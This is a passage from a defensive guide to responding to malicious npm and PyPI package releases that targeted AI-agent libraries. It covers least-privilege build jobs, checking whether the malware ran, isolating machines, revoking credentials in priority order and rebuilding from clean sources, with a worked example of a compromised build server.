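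A proxy is another service to run, and it can cause confusing errors. *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, which JFrog wrote for users of its proxy, shows that npm responds to a blocked release with "No matching version found", so a developer could spend an hour looking for a typing mistake.

A package proxy stores copies of releases, so it can keep serving malware that the public registry has removed. But its log records which computer downloaded which release and when, which is often the best evidence after an attack.

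### Build jobs with few secrets and little network access

LiteLLM's scanning job could reach far more secrets than it needed. A safer design divides the work:

1. One job installs the dependencies and runs the tests. It has no publishing, cloud or production model keys, and it can't request identity tokens.
2. A separate job releases the software. It has permission to publish but doesn't run the tests or any tool it doesn't need.

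On GitHub Actions, the maintainer gives the `id-token: write` permission only to the second job. The jobs also need separate caches, as the TanStack attack showed. If the second job must install dependencies to build the software, malware in those dependencies can still reach its credentials. GitHub recommends staged publishing to limit this risk.

The first job should also be allowed to connect only to the addresses it needs, such as the registry. An allowlist like this stopped the Mastra dropper in Likhith's test. An npm or pnpm install can usually work with access to the registry alone.

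Network access is harder to restrict in agent projects because their tests may need to call a model. A separate test key with a low spending limit reduces what a thief can gain. A list of allowed addresses can't stop every theft, because some malware, such as the TanStack worm, can send data through services the build already uses.

The main drawback is maintenance. Each new tool may need another address or permission, and builds fail until somebody adds it. A team that has time for only one of these changes should probably remove unneeded secrets, because that limits the damage no matter when or how the malware runs.

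### Finding out whether the malware ran

After an attack, a team first has to establish whether it installed a bad release and whether the malicious code started. The second question depends on the trigger:

| What started the malware | What shows that it probably ran |
|---|---|
| Install hook (Mastra) | An installation with scripts enabled |
| Startup file (LiteLLM 1.82.8, `agent-framework`) | Any later Python command in the same environment |
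| Import (`mistralai`) | A program or test on Linux that imported the package |
| Use (MemOS plugin) | An agent that started with the plugin installed |

Users can't answer either question from the current lockfile. Suppose a build server with no lockfile installed `@mastra/core` at 01:30 UTC on June 17 and ran the malware. A developer then created a lockfile at noon, after Mastra had removed the bad version, so npm recorded a clean version. The lockfile has never listed `easy-day-js`, even though the server is infected.

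Old lockfiles can show whether a project ever included the package. `git log -S easy-day-js -- package-lock.json` lists the commits that added or removed its name. If no committed version of the lockfile contains the name and every build used `npm ci`, those builds were probably safe. The search doesn't cover uncommitted work on a developer's computer, deleted branches or tools installed outside the project.

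Investigators need records from the time of the attack, including build logs, the package proxy's download log, package caches and container images built that day. They should copy these quickly, because npm keeps only ten log files by default and a developer who keeps working can lose the relevant one within an hour.

Penligent ranks the evidence, from a package that appears only in a manifest to signs that the second stage ran. A team that downloaded `easy-day-js` 1.11.22 with scripts disabled has much less to do than one that finds a connection to the attacker's server in its network log.

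Traces on the disk can confirm an infection, but their absence doesn't rule one out. Microsoft reports that the Mastra malware's dropper leaves two marker files, `.pkg_history` and `.pkg_logs`, in the temporary folder, while Snyk tells users to look for them in the home folder. A careful search covers both folders. If the records are incomplete and the machine held important keys, it is safer to assume that the code ran.

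### Isolating the machine and keeping the evidence

The next step is to disconnect the machine from the network, which stops the malware from sending more data or receiving commands. If it is a virtual machine, an administrator can block its traffic and save a snapshot of its disk and memory. If it is a physical computer, someone with the right experience should copy its memory before switching it off.

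Stopping the suspicious process or deleting the package before disconnecting the computer from the network can make things worse. The Mastra malware on macOS could install its persistence mechanism as it exited, and `pip uninstall` would have launched the `agent-framework` stealer again. Disconnecting first also helps with the TanStack worm, whose monitor deleted the user's files when GitHub rejected a stolen token. A disconnected computer can't receive that rejection, but the danger returns if somebody reconnects it with the monitor still installed.

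Even when deleting the package is safe, it isn't enough. The Mastra malware copied itself to other folders, and on some machines the attackers added a second backdoor. The stolen keys also keep working from any computer until somebody revokes them.

Isolation should take minutes. The team shouldn't wait for a full investigation, which can take days, before revoking credentials. Attackers may start using stolen keys within a day, as TeamPCP did.

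### Revoking credentials from a clean machine

The team should use a computer that never installed the package to revoke and replace credentials, because the malware can also steal any new key created on the infected machine.

The list should include everything the malware could have read, not only what researchers saw it collect. Users also need to delete the old keys, because with many services they keep working after a new key is created.

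Attackers may have set up their own access before the stolen key was revoked. Until GitHub changed the rules in July 2026, a stolen npm bypass token was enough to set up such access. After revoking a publishing token, maintainers should check the account's other tokens, the list of maintainers and the trusted publishing settings. On GitHub, they should look for unfamiliar SSH keys, workflows and branches.

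### Rebuilding and checking later releases

Rebuilding an infected machine from a clean image is safer than removing the malware piece by piece, because nobody can be sure of finding every change it made. The new machine shouldn't reuse the old one's package caches, and an administrator should delete the malicious release from any company mirror.

A fixed cutoff date helps keep malicious releases out of the new lockfile. `npm install --before=2026-06-16` ignores everything uploaded after that date, including every malicious Mastra release and both versions of `easy-day-js`. uv's `exclude-newer` and pip's `--uploaded-prior-to` also accept a date. The cutoff excludes recent fixes too, so the team should move it forward once the project has confirmed which new releases are clean.

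Simply choosing the highest version number is riskier. Snyk found that the Mastra attacker published some packages, such as `@mastra/schema-compat` 1.2.12, under higher numbers than the latest genuine release.

The team then has to check everything the infected machine built or published after the bad install. Malware could have changed a container image or a program while the machine was building it, even if the source code is clean. A valid signature or attestation doesn't prove that the output is safe, because an infected build can produce one. It is usually most practical to rebuild everything from that period and, where builds are reproducible, compare the new output with the old. If the team published packages, it should check the registry for versions nobody intended to release and warn anyone who uses them.

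### An example: a build server that installed `agent-framework`

Suppose a company called Acme runs GitHub Actions jobs on a build server in Azure. At 21:10 UTC on November 17, 2026, a nightly job installs the newest version of `agent-framework`, runs the tests and builds a container image for Acme's customer-support agent. Acme deploys the image at 21:25. Its engineers hear about the attack the next morning.

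The job's log shows that pip installed version 1.26.2. An engineer who checked only what pip installs today would find the clean version 1.26.0. The tests started Python after the install, so the stealer almost certainly ran. It also ran when the support agent started from the new image, which gave Acme a second exposure to deal with, because the stealer could read different secrets there, including the production model key.

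The engineers block the build server's network access and take a snapshot of the server. They stop every container made from the 21:25 image and keep one copy as evidence. They do this before replacing any keys, because an infected container restarted with new keys could send them to the attacker.

Working from a clean laptop, they then deal with the credentials in this order:

| Order | Credentials | Why |
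|---|---|---|
| 1 | npm and PyPI publishing tokens; GitHub tokens that can change code | The attacker could infect Acme's users, and earlier worms did this within minutes |
| 2 | Azure access of the build server, the workflow and the support agent | It may open Key Vault, where Acme stores its other keys |
| 3 | OpenAI, Anthropic and other model keys | The attacker can use them from anywhere at Acme's expense, and they take only minutes to replace |
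| 4 | Credentials for the agent's tools, such as databases, e-mail and Slack | They can expose customers' data or let the attacker send messages as Acme |
| 5 | Hugging Face tokens | A token with write access could let the attacker alter a model that the agent downloads |

The order has exceptions. If the agent's database is open to the internet and holds customer records, its password should come before the model keys. Two people can work on the list at once. But Acme should cut off the attacker's access to Key Vault before storing new keys there, or the attacker could read those too.

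Azure needs the most careful cleanup because tokens the stealer has already obtained can still work after Acme's administrator removes the workflow's trusted status. The administrator should also remove the affected identities' permissions, then watch the access logs for at least a day after the last infected container stopped.

The engineers create a new build server from a clean image and set uv's cutoff to the start of November 17. The cutoff allows version 1.26.0, which Read dates to November 12, but blocks both malicious releases and any later upload to the related projects that the suspicious `vibiret` account could publish to.

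Finally, they rebuild every image and package the old server produced after 21:10. They compare Acme's npm and PyPI releases with its release records and check its GitHub repositories for unexplained changes. If the Azure logs show that somebody used a stolen token to open Key Vault, they add every secret stored there to the list, including those for systems that never ran `agent-framework`.
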